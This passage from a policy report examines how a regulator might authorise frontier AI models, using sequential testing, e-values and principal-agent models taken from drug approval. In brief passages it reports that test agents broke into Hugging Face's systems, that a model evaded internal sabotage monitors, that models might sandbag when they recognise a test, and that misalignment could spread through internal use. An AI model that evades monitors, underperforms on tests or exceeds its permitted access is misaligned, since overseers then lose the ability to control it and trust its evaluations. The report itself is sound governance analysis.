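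Even the general version went to a limited set of organisations first. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that paying ChatGPT customers would get it "in the coming days". A stage that short may help a company find technical faults, but it leaves little time to learn about misuse.

### Choose what the authorisation covers

The regulator must also decide whether it is authorising a model, a model with its safeguards, a particular use or a whole company. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that the law should apply to large developers rather than to particular models or uses.

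A law that regulates models must define which ones it covers, and training compute has become a poor way to do that. Ball and Ramakrishnan point to OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model from 2024 that beat many frontier models at coding. It almost certainly fell below the compute threshold in California's proposed law. Lawmakers could instead cover models with known dangerous abilities, but developers would then have a reason not to test for those abilities. It is also hard to say when a modified model counts as new.

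Some dangers come from the company as a whole rather than from any one model. A company might fail to vet an employee who then sabotages its safety systems. It might also own a capable agent that lacks information about biological weapons and a weaker model that can supply it, and the two could be more dangerous together than apart. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare developers to banks, where a failure in the firm's processes can suddenly make a safe product risky.

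Their example of a legal test is whether a company spends more than $1 billion a year on frontier AI research, so nobody would need to decide which models were new. A company that met the test might have to report regularly on any dangerous abilities it had found in its models, released or not, and to report major decisions in between.

This works well for reporting, but a regulator needs evidence to grant permission, and an evaluation provides evidence about a particular model. In the running case, a model that passes its evaluation has a 2.4% probability of being dangerous, and each quarter of full release is worth 7.3. If the company's next model starts with a 10% probability of being dangerous, a quarter of full release is worth −1. A company-wide permission based on the first model's result would allow the company to release both.

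Ball and Ramakrishnan are mainly concerned with which companies the law should cover, and they accept that some requirements on those companies could concern models. Their proposal therefore allows a regulator to use a company's spending to decide whether it needs authorisation, and to make the company responsible for security and reporting, while still authorising each model separately.

The authorisation should specify the safeguards as well as the model, since Fable 5 and Mythos 5 differ only in their safeguards. On one cybersecurity benchmark in Anthropic's results, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 67.6% without safeguards, while Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic restricted to vetted organisations, scored 61.7%. An authorisation that named only Opus 5.5 would also permit the version without safeguards, which outscored the restricted model on this test.

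The regulator can also limit what a model is used for, as Anthropic did when it restricted Mythos Preview to cybersecurity. But such limits are not enough by themselves because, as Ball and Ramakrishnan note, users can rarely tell whether training has left a model with a tendency to deceive them.

The regulator still has to decide when an update needs a fresh evaluation. In the running case, suppose an update might make a safe model dangerous but cannot make a dangerous one safe. The old result still justifies full release if the chance that the update would make a safe model dangerous is below about 6.8%, because the total probability of danger then stays under the break-even point of 9.1%. A new menu in the app would easily meet this test, but months of extra training in finding software flaws probably would not.

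### Models in use before release

If authorisation begins at release, the regulator has no say during the weeks or months when the developer is already using the model internally. Anthropic's staff began using an early version of Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026, six weeks before its launch to partners. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) describes heavy use of the model as an autonomous agent, sometimes without close supervision, for work that included research and training other models.

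Anthropic was worried that Mythos Preview might damage its internal systems, so for the first time it held a 24-hour review before allowing widespread internal use. The model passed, but Anthropic found errors in its own training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes during development. It thought these errors posed no significant risk with this model, but that the same standard of care would be inadequate for more capable ones.

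Internal use can also harm outsiders. In 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI believes that the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented this. A regulator that reviewed only the public products could therefore have missed the danger.

Developers might use some models internally and never release them. Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine a developer that keeps a powerful model to itself and uses it to make money on the financial markets. They also warn that a company could use a misaligned model, one that pursues aims its developer did not intend, to build later models or monitor the company's security. The misalignment could then spread to models the regulator has not yet seen.

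Companies' own policies cover part of this gap. In its December 2025 comparison of 12 developers, METR found that eight had set conditions for halting development and nine for halting deployment. OpenAI's policy requires safeguards during development for any model at its "Critical" level, whether or not the company plans to release it.

OpenAI had to apply this rule to Astra in August. According to *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level, so it paused any internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements. It also delayed a large training run for future versions of Astra until 28 August, when new safety and security requirements were in place. OpenAI itself wrote those requirements and decided when it had met them.

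Smith mentions a simpler option, in which the developer needs a licence only to deploy a model but must show that it trained the model safely. This would give developers a reason to be careful from the start. But the regulator would learn of a failure only when the developer applied for the licence, too late if somebody had already stolen the model.

Approving every test version separately would be impractical because a developer may produce many in a week. The regulator could instead give the developer one renewable authorisation for internal use up to a stated level of ability. A test version above that level would need its own review before staff could use it widely, let it act on live systems or use it to help train other models. Anthropic's 24-hour review suggests that a first check need not delay work for long.

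After that check, the company would have to keep monitoring the model, but monitoring can fail. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra could sometimes evade the company's internal monitors when testers asked it to carry out sabotage, so the authorisation should also limit what the model can access. Anthropic, for example, did not give Mythos Preview permission to manage access controls.

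## Set the evidence needed for renewal

Anthropic released Fable 5 without stating a pass mark for its jailbreak tests. A developer that decides afterwards what counts as good enough can nearly always find a reason to go ahead, and so can a regulator once hospitals and banks depend on the model. The regulator should therefore write the renewal rule before anyone sees the results. In *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, the UK's AI Security Institute set itself the goal of defining in advance which results would cross a threshold, although it thought the science was too young to certify any system as safe.

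### Claim, measure and pass mark

A renewal rule starts with a claim that a test could prove wrong. "The model is safe" is too vague to test. For general access, the claim might be that skilled users get a working cyberattack out of the model in fewer than 1% of attempts. The rule then has to specify which version of the model and its safeguards the testers use, who the testers are, how long each attempt lasts and who judges whether it worked.

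The developer should have to support the claim, rather than the regulator having to disprove it. Otherwise a developer could win renewal with a test too weak to find anything. In *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) point out that one failure shows that a system is not robust, but passing a targeted audit does not show that it is. They prove that a long enough audit can certify the whole system if the auditor's method would eventually find a failure whenever one existed, but in practice auditors often use only 10 to 50 cases.

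If 1% of attempts on a model succeed, the probability that 300 independent attempts all fail is 0.99<sup>300</sup>, or 4.9%. A pass mark of no successes in 300 would therefore wrongly pass such a model about one time in 20.

The regulator must decide beforehand what happens after an inconclusive result, such as one successful attempt, and the pass mark must allow for any extra attempts. If the regulator plans 473 attempts from the start and allows one success, the error rate is also 5%. But if it plans 300 and adds another 173 only when the first batch contains one success, the model gets two chances to pass, and the error rate rises to 7.5%.

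AISI piloted a three-tier way of handling doubtful results. It first ran quick automated tests, which took one to two weeks, including checks and reporting. Worrying results led to another week or two of tests with more human effort, and serious results led to several weeks of work by experts. All three tiers would fit into a quarter. But a dangerous model that passed the automated tests would not get the deeper ones, and AISI did not yet know how often this would happen.

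### Why repeated looks mislead

A dangerous model gets a new chance to pass each time its authorisation comes up for renewal. If each attempt is independent and has a 5% chance of wrongly passing the model, the chance that it passes at least once is 18.5% over four attempts and 33.7% over eight.

The evaluation in the running case is weaker, since a dangerous model gets a clean result 20% of the time. If the developer could retake it every quarter until the result was clean, 59% of dangerous models would pass within a year. A regulator that saw only the clean result would put the probability that the model was dangerous at 2.4%, when the correct figure was 6.2%.

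Testers can make the same mistake within a single evaluation by checking the results every day and stopping when they like them. The usual measure of evidence is the p-value, which here is the probability of getting a result at least as good as the one observed if the model were dangerous. Zhou and colleagues note that anyone who keeps checking a p-value for long enough is certain to get a "significant" result, even when there is no real effect.

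Clinical trials have the same problem, because doctors want to stop early if a drug clearly works. Statisticians solved it with group-sequential testing, in which they fix the number of looks in advance and divide the 5% error budget among them. An equal split over four looks gives each one 1.25%. Because each look reuses the data from earlier ones, Pocock's 1977 design can allow a little under 2% at each. O'Brien and Fleming's 1979 design requires very strong evidence at the early looks and leaves most of the error budget for the last.

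An AI regulator could use either design for a single evaluation with planned interim looks at the data. Neither suits an open-ended series of renewals, because the error budget eventually runs out.

### Keep a running score

In 1945, Abraham Wald published a test that does not need a fixed number of looks. It uses the likelihood ratio, which here is how many times more probable a result is if the model is safe than if it is dangerous. In the running case, the ratio is 0.9/0.2 = 4.5 for a clean result and 0.1/0.8 = 0.125 for a flag. The regulator starts with a score of 1 and multiplies it by the ratio for each new result. It approves the model if the score reaches an upper limit, refuses it if the score falls to a lower limit, and otherwise keeps testing.

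With an upper limit of 20, at most 5% of dangerous models will wrongly pass, however often the regulator checks the results. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of statistical practice, describes this kind of score as the winnings of a gambler who bets against a hypothesis in a game that is fair if the hypothesis is true. Here, the hypothesis is that the model is dangerous. If it is, each result multiplies the gambler's money by 4.5 with probability 0.2 and by 0.125 with probability 0.8, which averages exactly 1. No rule for when to stop can make a fair game profitable on average. If more than 5% of dangerous models reached a score of 20, a gambler who always stopped there would profit on average, so the share cannot exceed 5%. In the running case, it is just over 4%.

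Statisticians call a score with this property an e-value, or an e-process if the testers update it after every result. The guarantee still holds if they choose each test based on earlier results and stop whenever they like.

Two clean results bring the score to 20.25, which is enough to pass, and 81% of safe models pass this way. If the first result is a flag, the model then needs four clean results to pass. By the fifth test, 94% of safe models have passed. With a lower limit of 0.1, the regulator refuses at most 10% of safe models, and about 3% in this example.

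A score between the limits justifies further testing, but not always continued use of the model. After one flag, the probability that the model is dangerous is 47%, and another quarter of limited release would cause an average loss of 4.2. The regulator should therefore suspend outside use while testing continues.

A similar guarantee can cover failures that nobody has thought of. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) gives developers a method for deciding when they have tested enough. After each test session, the method calculates an upper limit on the chance that the next session will reveal a new kind of failure. The developer can check this limit as often as it likes and stop testing once the limit falls below a level chosen in advance. A failure need not count as new if existing fixes would deal with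 it.

The basic method assumes that the test sessions are independent and resemble use after release. Sessions with vetted partners may therefore be a poor guide to general access, although an extension by Li and colleagues corrects for known differences in the tasks. The limit also covers only how often new failures occur, not their severity, so a 1-in-1,000 chance of a new failure could mean a badly formatted table or a deleted database.

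### Cap the errors or maximise the value?

Under the expected-value rule from the running case, the regulator releases a model once the probability of danger falls below 9.1%. If the probability starts at 10%, a score of only 1.11 is needed to reach that threshold, so one clean result is enough. The table compares this rule with the 5% cap.

| Results so far | Score | Probability of danger | With a 5% cap | With the expected-value rule |
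|---|---|---|---|---|
| One clean | 4.5 | 2.4% | Test again | Full release |
| Two clean | 20.25 | 0.5% | Full release | Full release |
| One flag | 0.125 | 47% | Test again | No release |
| One flag, then two clean | 2.5 | 4.2% | Test again | Full release |
| One flag, then four clean | 51 | 0.2% | Full release | Full release |
| Two flags | 0.016 | 88% | Refuse | No release |

With one test a quarter, the cap delays full release by at least a quarter. Compared with releasing after one clean result, it lowers the expected harm over the year from 7 to 2 but reduces benefits by about 9, so the year's net value falls from 18.2 to 14.3.

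In return, the regulator is protected if its starting probability is wrong. If 30% of such models were dangerous, releasing after one clean result would lose 1.4 over the year, while waiting for two would gain 6.7. The 5% cap does not depend on the starting probability.

However, the cap limits only the share of dangerous models that pass. The proportion of dangerous models among those that pass also depends on how many submitted models are dangerous. After two clean results, that proportion is 0.5% if one in ten submitted models is dangerous, but 31% if nine in ten are. *Sharp Results for Hypothesis Testing with Risk-Sensitive Agents* (2024) finds a limit to how tightly a regulator can control this proportion without assumptions about applicants' beliefs and behaviour.

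The cap also does not vary with the stakes. If a dangerous model did 10,000 units of harm in a quarter of full release, the expected-value rule would require a score of 111, or four clean results, so a limit of 20 would be too low. In *Designing persuasive experiments*, Adusumilli and Vemulapati (2026) criticise clinical trials for using a 5% threshold whatever the context. They propose that the regulator set a minimum expected benefit to society and let the company choose any trial design that meets it. Without that minimum, a company free to stop when it liked would do so as soon as the evidence was just enough for approval. In their simulations, their proposal needs 48% fewer patients than conventional trials with the same benefit to society.

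A regulator can require both a score of 20 and a probability of danger below break-even. The score is the harder requirement to meet in the running case, but the probability would be harder to meet for a model that could do far more damage.

### Make a bad application a losing bet

The renewal rule also affects who applies. *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (Ramdas and Wang, 2024) explains that ordinary testing does not discourage a company from applying when it knows its drug is a placebo. *Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing* (Bates, Jordan and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a trial that costs $10 million and approves 80% of good drugs and 5% of useless ones. If approval is worth $100 million, a company with a useless drug expects to lose $5 million, so it does not apply. If approval is worth $1 billion, the same company expects to gain $40 million. If 20 useless drugs were tested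 for every good one, 56% of the approved drugs would be useless.

Bates and colleagues propose that the regulator cap an applicant's profit based on the evidence, so that an applicant with a bad product cannot expect to earn back its fee. They prove that the cap achieves this exactly when the permitted profit divided by the fee is an e-value. If approval is all-or-nothing, the chance that a bad product passes must be no more than the fee divided by the profit permitted on approval.

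A limit of 20 therefore guarantees deterrence only if release is worth no more than 20 times what the developer pays to apply. If release were worth $1 billion, the regulator could keep the limit at 20 by charging a fee of $50 million. With a fee of $10 million, it would have to raise the limit to 100.

Bates and colleagues also test simplified versions of the FDA's rules, assuming that trials cost $50 million. If the FDA requires two successful trials, a company with a placebo expects to lose money even when approval is worth $10 billion. If one success in two trials is enough, as in a loose version of accelerated approval, the same company expects to make $444 million.

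*Strategic Hypothesis Testing* (Chen, Hossain and Chen, 2025) also lets the applicant choose the size of the trial. An applicant whose product is below the regulator's standard does best with the smallest trial allowed, so the rule needs a minimum amount of testing. The paper also finds a critical error rate at which only products that meet the standard are worth submitting. A stricter rule keeps out good products but no more bad ones. In the paper's data on three categories of drugs, the usual 5% error rate roughly suits a drug with median revenue.

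These results assume that applicants know how good their products are. A fee can discourage bluffing, but a frontier developer that sincerely believes a dangerous model is safe will still pay it, so the regulator needs the evaluation to catch such mistakes.

### Let the licence grow with the score

*Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (Singh, Rodemann and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to AI, with a licence whose size rises with the evidence. In the sequential version, the licence equals the developer's fee multiplied by its running score, up to a cap. The licence limits how much the developer may earn, though a regulator might find it easier to limit the number of users.

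Suppose the fee in the running case is $10 million and the cap is $200 million. One clean result gives the developer a licence worth $45 million, and a second raises its value to the cap. If the first result is a flag, the licence is worth only $1.25 million. Before the first test, a developer with a dangerous model expects a licence worth 0.2 × 45 + 0.8 × 1.25 = $10 million, which only covers its fee. A developer with a safe model expects $40.6 million. Singh and colleagues set the cap to at least about 2.7 times the fee so that a developer with a good model can always expect a profit.

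The method was tested on two image classifiers that tell waterbirds from landbirds. In the training photographs, 95% of the waterbirds appeared against water, so a classifier could do well by relying on the background. With a fee of 15 and a cap of 250, the licence of a classifier trained to avoid this shortcut grew to the cap. A classifier trained in the usual way never earned back its fee. The experiment shows that the calculation works, but the regulator had a clear definition of a bad classifier, and a bad frontier model is much harder to define.

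Singh and colleagues also prove that no such scheme can deter every bad provider and keep every good one unless every mixture of failing models also counts as failing and the set of failing models includes its boundary. Suppose a regulator requires a model to refuse at least 70% of dangerous requests in both biology and hacking. One model refuses 95% in biology and 55% in hacking, and another does the reverse. Both fail, but a provider that sends each request to one of them at random, with equal probability, refuses 75% in both subjects and passes. Checklists that require a model to pass every test usually have this weakness.

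The regulator could reject all such mixtures, but it would also reject some good models with similar results. It could also use a single weighted score. If it has enough access to test each model separately, it can authorise each one by name and prevent the trick.

A regulator that withdraws a model cannot recover the profit the developer has already made, so permission that grows in stages needs one more condition. *Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation* (Chugg, Ghosh and Ramdas, 2026) derives how much the regulator can safely offer. If a stage is worth r to the developer and opens when the score first reaches a, a developer with a bad model can expect at most r/a from it. The sum of r/a over all the stages must therefore not exceed the fee.

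With a fee of $10 million, the regulator could open a partner stage worth $18 million at a score of 4.5 and general release worth $120 million at a score of 20. Dividing each stage's value by its required score gives $4 million and $6 million, which together equal the fee. But if the regulator opened the partner stage before any test, as in the running case, the full $18 million would count against the fee. A developer with a dangerous model would then apply for the partner stage alone. To prevent this, the regulator could raise the fee or limit what the developer earns from early partners.

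### Ten runs of one benchmark are not ten pieces of evidence

The 5% cap lowers the year's value so much in the running case mainly because the second test takes another quarter. If two teams could run independent evaluations in the first quarter, requiring clean results from both would make the year worth 20.6, more than either earlier plan, provided the second result adds new evidence.

Suppose the evaluation misses 20 dangerous models in 100 because its questions don't test for what makes them dangerous. Those 20 will pass every run. Ten clean runs would raise the score to about 3.4 million, but they provide no more evidence than the first run, which had a ratio of 4.5. Requiring two clean results would let through 20% of dangerous models, instead of the roughly 4% expected if the runs were independent.

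Most tests overlap only partly. If a dangerous model that has passed one test has a 60% chance of passing each later test, while a safe model still has a 90% chance, each later clean result multiplies the score by only 1.5. The developer then needs five clean results to reach a score of 20.

The regulator learns more from a second test if its weaknesses differ from those of the first. AISI combines automated questions, long tasks for AI agents, attacks by experts and experiments that compare people working with and without AI. A test by a different team with new questions would also help, but less if the model deliberately underperforms whenever it recognises a test.

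The error rates are often little more than guesses. To measure how often an evaluation catches dangerous models, the regulator needs models it already knows to be dangerous, and there are few of these. Suppose it finds 20 and the evaluation flags 16. The best estimate of the detection rate is 80%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 56% to 94%. The likelihood ratio of a clean result could then be from about 2 to 16.

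If the true detection rate were 40%, a dangerous model would get two clean results in a row 36% of the time. The gambler's money would grow by a factor of 2.75 per test on average, so the game would no longer be fair and the 5% cap would not hold. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) describes a milder form of this problem in a method for monitoring AI systems as they work. When users estimate the likelihood ratio from past cases, the method's guarantee is no longer exact and holds only with high probability.

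A cautious regulator can calculate the score from the lowest detection rate that its evidence supports. If that rate is 56%, a clean result has a likelihood ratio of about 2.1, and the developer needs five independent clean results to reach 20. A regulator with no known dangerous models to try the evaluation on cannot honestly promise a 5% cap, so it has to rely more on keeping early use small and easy to reverse.

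## Set the threshold when the developer runs the tests and knows more

So far this report has assumed that the regulator can call for another test whenever the results are inconclusive. In practice the developer often runs the tests and pays for them, and it can drop its application at any time. It may also know things about the model that the regulator does not. Under these conditions, the approval threshold (the strength of evidence the regulator requires for approval) affects how much evidence the regulator sees.

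### Why a developer stops testing too soon

Suppose a further round of tests costs the developer 4, in the units of the running case, and a year of release is worth 30 to it. The developer breaks even on the round when the model's chance of passing is 4/30, or about 13%. Below that it stops testing, though society would sometimes want it to continue. A year of full release of a safe model is worth 40 to society, including the developer's 30. If the chance of passing is 12% and no dangerous model could pass, the round has an expected benefit to society of 4.8 and costs 4. The developer's own expected benefit is only 3.6, so it stops testing.

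Asking for more evidence can make this worse. Suppose 1,000 models have had poor results so far, and 200 of them are safe. If they all took a large round of tests, costing 4 per model, 160 of the safe models and 4 of the dangerous ones would pass. The regulator could release those 164 models, or first require them to pass the running case's evaluation, which would cost another 4 each. The last three columns of the table are averages over all 1,000 models.

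| Requirement | Safe models released | Dangerous models released | Value to society before testing costs | Developer's expected revenue | Developer's expected testing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large round only | 160 | 4 | 4.8 | 4.9 | 4.0 |
| Large round and evaluation | 144 | 0.8 | 5.4 | 4.3 | 4.7 |

A regulator that does not pay for the tests would like to require both rounds of tests, but no developer would start, because it would expect to spend 4.7 and earn 4.3. Promising release after the large round is worth 4.8 to the regulator, so it does better with that promise than by requiring both rounds and getting nothing.

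### A threshold that falls after bad evidence

McClellan (2022), in *Experimentation and Approval Mechanisms*, works out the best promise a regulator can make in this position. In his model, the developer pays for most or all of the testing, can quit at any time, and wants approval more than the regulator does. The regulator can commit in advance to how it will respond to every possible sequence of results, but it cannot pay the developer or charge it a fee.

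Both sides see the evidence as it arrives. It adds up to a running total, X, which drifts upwards at an average rate μ if the product is good and downwards at the same rate if it is bad. Random noise, whose size is σ, partly hides the drift. Both sides hold a belief Z, the natural logarithm of the odds that the product is good:

Z = Z<sub>0</sub> + (2μ/σ²)(X − X<sub>0</sub>)

Here Z<sub>0</sub> and X<sub>0</sub> are the starting values. Each point of evidence counts for more when the drift is fast or the noise is small. Time does not appear in the formula, so a product that gained three points in a week is as likely to be good as one that took a year to gain them.

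The regulator calculates Z by adding the logarithm of the running score from the previous section to the logarithm of the starting odds. In the running case, the odds that a model is safe start at 9 to 1, so Z starts at 2.2. A clean result adds 1.5 and a flag subtracts 2.1. Break-even is at 2.3, where the odds are 10 to 1.

A regulator that ran the tests itself would approve at one fixed level of Z and refuse at another. McClellan shows that fixed levels are no longer best when the developer can quit. If the evidence falls so far that the developer gives up, the regulator gets nothing. If the regulator instead lowers the approval threshold a little at that point, keeping it above break-even, the developer continues and some products will be approved to the regulator's benefit. The regulator loses nothing when the evidence never falls that far, because the original threshold still applies.

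The best rule therefore starts with a constant threshold. If the evidence weakens to the point where the developer would quit, the regulator starts to lower the threshold, just enough to keep the developer testing. The threshold stays where it is if results improve, and falls again only if the evidence reaches a new low. If the evidence falls to a fixed lower limit, the regulator refuses the product. The regulator needs to track only the current evidence and its lowest point so far.

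Suppose that evidence in the running case arrives continuously, at a rate of about one evaluation for every 4 the developer spends, and that delay costs nothing. If the regulator approves at a 0.5% probability of danger, the developer will keep testing until that probability reaches about 80%. If the regulator relaxed the threshold to the break-even probability of 9.1%, the developer would keep testing until about 88%.

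The concessions increase the number of wrongful approvals. With a fixed threshold, every approved product is equally likely to be bad, however long the tests took, but with a falling threshold, products approved after long testing are more likely to be bad because many of them met a lower threshold. In the example, about 1 in 180 of the models approved at the original threshold would be dangerous, compared with 1 in 11 of those approved at break-even.

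A regulator can also lower its threshold unintentionally if it disregards a failed evaluation when the developer applies again. In the running case, two clean results would then satisfy the 5% cap, even though the earlier flag raises the probability of danger from 0.5% to 4.2%. McClellan makes the same point about drug companies that run a second trial to the same standard after a failed one. Allowing this may be sensible, but the regulator should keep the first result on file and make the concession deliberately.

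McClellan's example of a deliberate concession is the FDA's 2018 proposal to drop one of its criteria for success in trials of Alzheimer's drugs, after repeated failures had discouraged companies from investing. That case involved many drugs, whereas his model has only one product.

### A fast track for confident developers

Suppose two developers have run early tests in private. One puts the probability that its model is dangerous at 2%, and the other at 50%. The regulator would like to approve the first developer's model sooner. But if it offered a lower threshold to any developer that claimed to be confident its model was safe, both would claim it.

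McClellan finds that the regulator can offer a choice of two tracks if the confident developer's confidence is high enough. The fast track starts with a low threshold. If the evidence falls to a set failure level, the developer leaves the fast track and the threshold jumps up. The developer can keep testing, and the threshold gradually falls if the evidence reaches new lows. On the ordinary track, the threshold falls as described above.

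The two developers choose different tracks because they disagree about how likely failure is. In the running case, the confident developer puts the probability that the evaluation raises a flag at 11%, and the doubtful one puts it at 45%. Suppose that passing on the fast track is worth 5 more to a developer than the ordinary track, and failing on it is worth 20 less. The confident developer then expects to gain about 2 by choosing the fast track, while the doubtful one would expect to lose about 6 and so stays on the ordinary track.

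The regulator can punish failure only a limited amount, because a developer can always quit. In McClellan's model, the regulator raises the threshold just high enough that a doubtful developer posing as a confident one would give up at once. Refusing the product outright would not deter the doubtful developer any more than this, and it would stop a confident developer that had been unlucky from producing further evidence.

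If the developers choose as intended, the fast track can require less evidence without adding risk. After one clean result, the confident developer's model has a 0.45% probability of being dangerous, about the same as an average model after two. If the doubtful developer's model were also approved after one clean result, the probability would be 18%.

Separating confident developers from doubtful ones can also lead to wrongful approvals. The ordinary track has to be attractive enough that a doubtful developer won't pretend to be confident. The regulator may therefore have to promise approval below break-even, where it expects the product to do more harm than good. It would grant such an approval only if its promise were binding.

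Even so, McClellan proves that the regulator does better with a developer that knows for certain whether its product is good than with one that knows nothing. A developer that knows its product is bad quits sooner than an uninformed one offered the same falling threshold. The FDA's expedited programmes have a similar structure to his fast track. They accept weaker evidence for selected drugs, and a drug can lose its place if its trials go badly.

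### What if the regulator cannot keep its promise?

In the example of 1,000 models, the regulator promised to release a model after one large round of tests. Once a developer has paid for that round and passed, the regulator can gain an expected 3.9 by demanding the evaluation after all. The developer would agree, since paying a further 4 now gives it an 88% chance of earning 30. But a developer that expects this will not pay for the first round.

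*Research and the Approval Process* (Henry and Ottaviani, 2019) compares three ways of dividing power between a developer and an evaluator, using thresholds that do not depend on past results.

- The developer can apply only once, and the evaluator must then decide on the evidence it has. The developer stops testing as soon as the evaluator would break even.
- The evaluator can always ask for more evidence but cannot bind itself. This produces the strictest threshold, and the developer gives up earliest.
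- The evaluator commits to a threshold before testing starts. It chooses one between the other two, to encourage the developer to keep going.

Wrongful approvals are most common in the first arrangement and least common in the second, while wrongful refusals follow the opposite order. Both sides prefer a committed threshold because it gives the evaluator more testing and the developer a better chance of approval.

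Henry and Ottaviani see the same sequence in the history of American drug regulation. At first, companies decided for themselves when to sell a drug. A 1938 law led to a regulator that could ask for more data, and 1962 amendments let it set standards before research began.

If testing and delay cost nothing, a committed evaluator makes no mistakes. When they cost enough, society does better under the first arrangement, because the other two lead developers to abandon too many good products. This result does not show that AI developers can safely be left to decide when they have tested enough, because it counts only the gains and losses of the developer and the evaluator. If the evaluator is a customer who ignores harm to other people, the calculation leaves out most of what worries a regulator of frontier AI.

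A regulator that also considers the burden of testing may prefer to commit to a stricter threshold. Henry and Ottaviani give the example of unpromising drugs, where a strict threshold saves patients from taking part in pointless trials. Skilled outside testers of AI models are also scarce, and a regulator might not want them to spend months on a model that will almost certainly fail.

McClellan is more optimistic about regulators that cannot commit to a rule in advance. He shows that when the developer has no private information, an equilibrium without commitment can produce the same outcome as his falling threshold. This is impossible in Henry and Ottaviani's analysis because both sides respond only to the current evidence, while McClellan's threshold also depends on the lowest point the evidence has reached. A regulator that deals with the same few developers every year has a reason to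 honour its past concessions.

Announcing a deadline does not replace commitment. *Dynamic Screening with Stochastic Evidence* (Honryo, 2026) studies an evaluator that learns from evidence and from which applicants drop out, and finds that a deadline makes the evaluator worse off without commitment.

### When the developer wants to continue too long

In these models, the developer would rather test less. During a limited release, the developer often prefers to test more because early use earns money.

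Guo (2016), in *Dynamic Delegation of Experimentation*, studies an agent that values successes more than the principal does and has private information about how likely they are. Hörner and Skrzypacz describe the solution in their survey of the economics of learning. The principal updates its belief from the public results, as if the agent had no private information, and ends the experiment when that belief falls to a cut-off. Until then, the agent is free to continue or stop.

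For example, suppose hospitals try out a diagnostic model. A useful model has a 50% chance of producing a clear success in each quarter of the trial, and a useless one never produces any. The regulator starts at a 50% probability that the model is useful. That probability falls to 33% after one quarter without a success, 20% after two and 11% after three. If the cut-off is 15%, the trial ends after three quarters without a success.

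A developer that privately started at 80% would still be at 33% when the trial ended, and a regulator that knew this would have let it continue. A developer that started at 20% would be at 11% after one quarter. A fully informed regulator would stop the trial then, but a developer whose own stopping point is 8% would continue for another quarter. Guo finds that these errors hold in general, with pessimistic agents experimenting for too long and the most optimistic ones not long enough.

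This cut-off resembles Koh and Sanguanmoo's speed limit, and it also works without promises from the principal. At each moment before the cut-off, the principal is content to leave the choice to the agent. According to Hörner and Skrzypacz, this is no longer true if the agent has the opposite bias. The principal would then later want to change the best contract.

For the same model, a regulator may have to encourage the developer to finish tests before release, and then prevent the developer from extending a limited release that is going badly. Only the first task requires a promise about the threshold.

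### A choice of tests, or a payment

A regulator might be able to say which tests it will accept even if it cannot promise approval. In *Delegating Experiments*, Wittbrodt and Yoder (2025) give the principal, here the regulator, only this power. They prove that it should always offer a menu of tests from which developers with different private information choose differently, so that their choices reveal what they know.

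Suppose one developer privately puts the probability of danger at 20% and another at 50%. The regulator offers them a choice of two tests. One is the evaluation from the running case, which now costs 11.5 and passes 90% of safe models and 20% of dangerous ones. The other is a shorter test with a strict pass mark, which costs 4 and passes 60% of safe models and 5% of dangerous ones. Release is still worth 30. The first developer expects a profit of 11.3 from the evaluation and 10.7 from the short test, so it chooses the evaluation. The second expects 5.0 from the evaluation and 5.8 from the short test, so it chooses the short test.

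The regulator can infer each developer's starting belief from its choice of test. Given that inference, a model that passes the evaluation has a 5.3% probability of being dangerous, and one that passes the short test has a 7.7% probability. Both probabilities are below break-even, so the regulator is willing to approve the models without having promised anything.

The short test rejects 40% of the safe models that take it. Wittbrodt and Yoder find more generally that all but the most confident developers take a test that wrongly rejects too many good products. The regulator may also do best to exclude some developers by offering them no informative test they would want to take.

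If the principal can pay the agent, it has another way to keep the work going. *Optimal Contracts for Experimentation* (Halac, Kartik and Liu, 2016) considers a project that may be impossible and an agent whose ability is fixed and hidden, and whose effort the principal cannot see. A regulator would be in this position if it hired an outside team to look for a universal jailbreak without knowing how skilled the team was or whether such a jailbreak existed.

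The best contracts can pay a bonus that rises over time. Suppose a month's work costs the team 4 and has a 50% chance of finding a jailbreak if one exists. If the team starts with a 50% probability that one exists, its chance of success in the first month is 25%, and it needs a bonus of at least 16 to cover the cost. After a month without success, its chance falls to 17% and the bonus has to be at least 24. After two months, the figures are 10% and 40. The exact schedule also has to discourage the team from putting off work until the bonus is larger. Alternatively, the principal can pay in advance and charge a penalty for each month without success.

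The principal offers different contracts to high-ability and low-ability teams, and the low-ability team usually stops searching too early. If its contract lasted longer, a high-ability team could profit by pretending to have low ability. Halac and colleagues show that this early stopping is a problem only when both ability and effort are hidden. An unsuccessful search by a low-ability team therefore gives a regulator less reassurance than the team's fee might suggest.

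The table compares the five models.

| Model | Who decides when to stop | What the principal can promise | Payments | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| McClellan | The developer can quit, and the regulator can refuse | A full rule for approval | None | The threshold falls after bad evidence, and confident developers may choose a fast track |
| Henry and Ottaviani | The developer | Nothing, or a fixed threshold | None in the basic model | A committed threshold is more lenient than an uncommitted one |
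| Guo | The agent, up to a cut-off | No promise needed | None | The cut-off depends only on public results |
| Wittbrodt and Yoder | The developer picks one test from a menu | Which tests it will accept, but not approval | None | The choice of test reveals what the developer knows |
| Halac and colleagues | The agent, up to an end date | A full contract | Bonuses or penalties | Less able agents stop too early |

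### Do the results carry over to frontier models?

None of these models was built for frontier AI, where the case for a falling threshold looks weaker than it does for medicines. That case depends on developers giving up because tests are expensive compared with the reward. If a round of tests costs $10 million and release is worth $1 billion, a developer will keep testing until its chance of passing falls below 1%. Even in the continuous version of the running case, where tests are much more expensive relative to release, relaxing the threshold from 0.5% to 9.1% led to very little extra testing.

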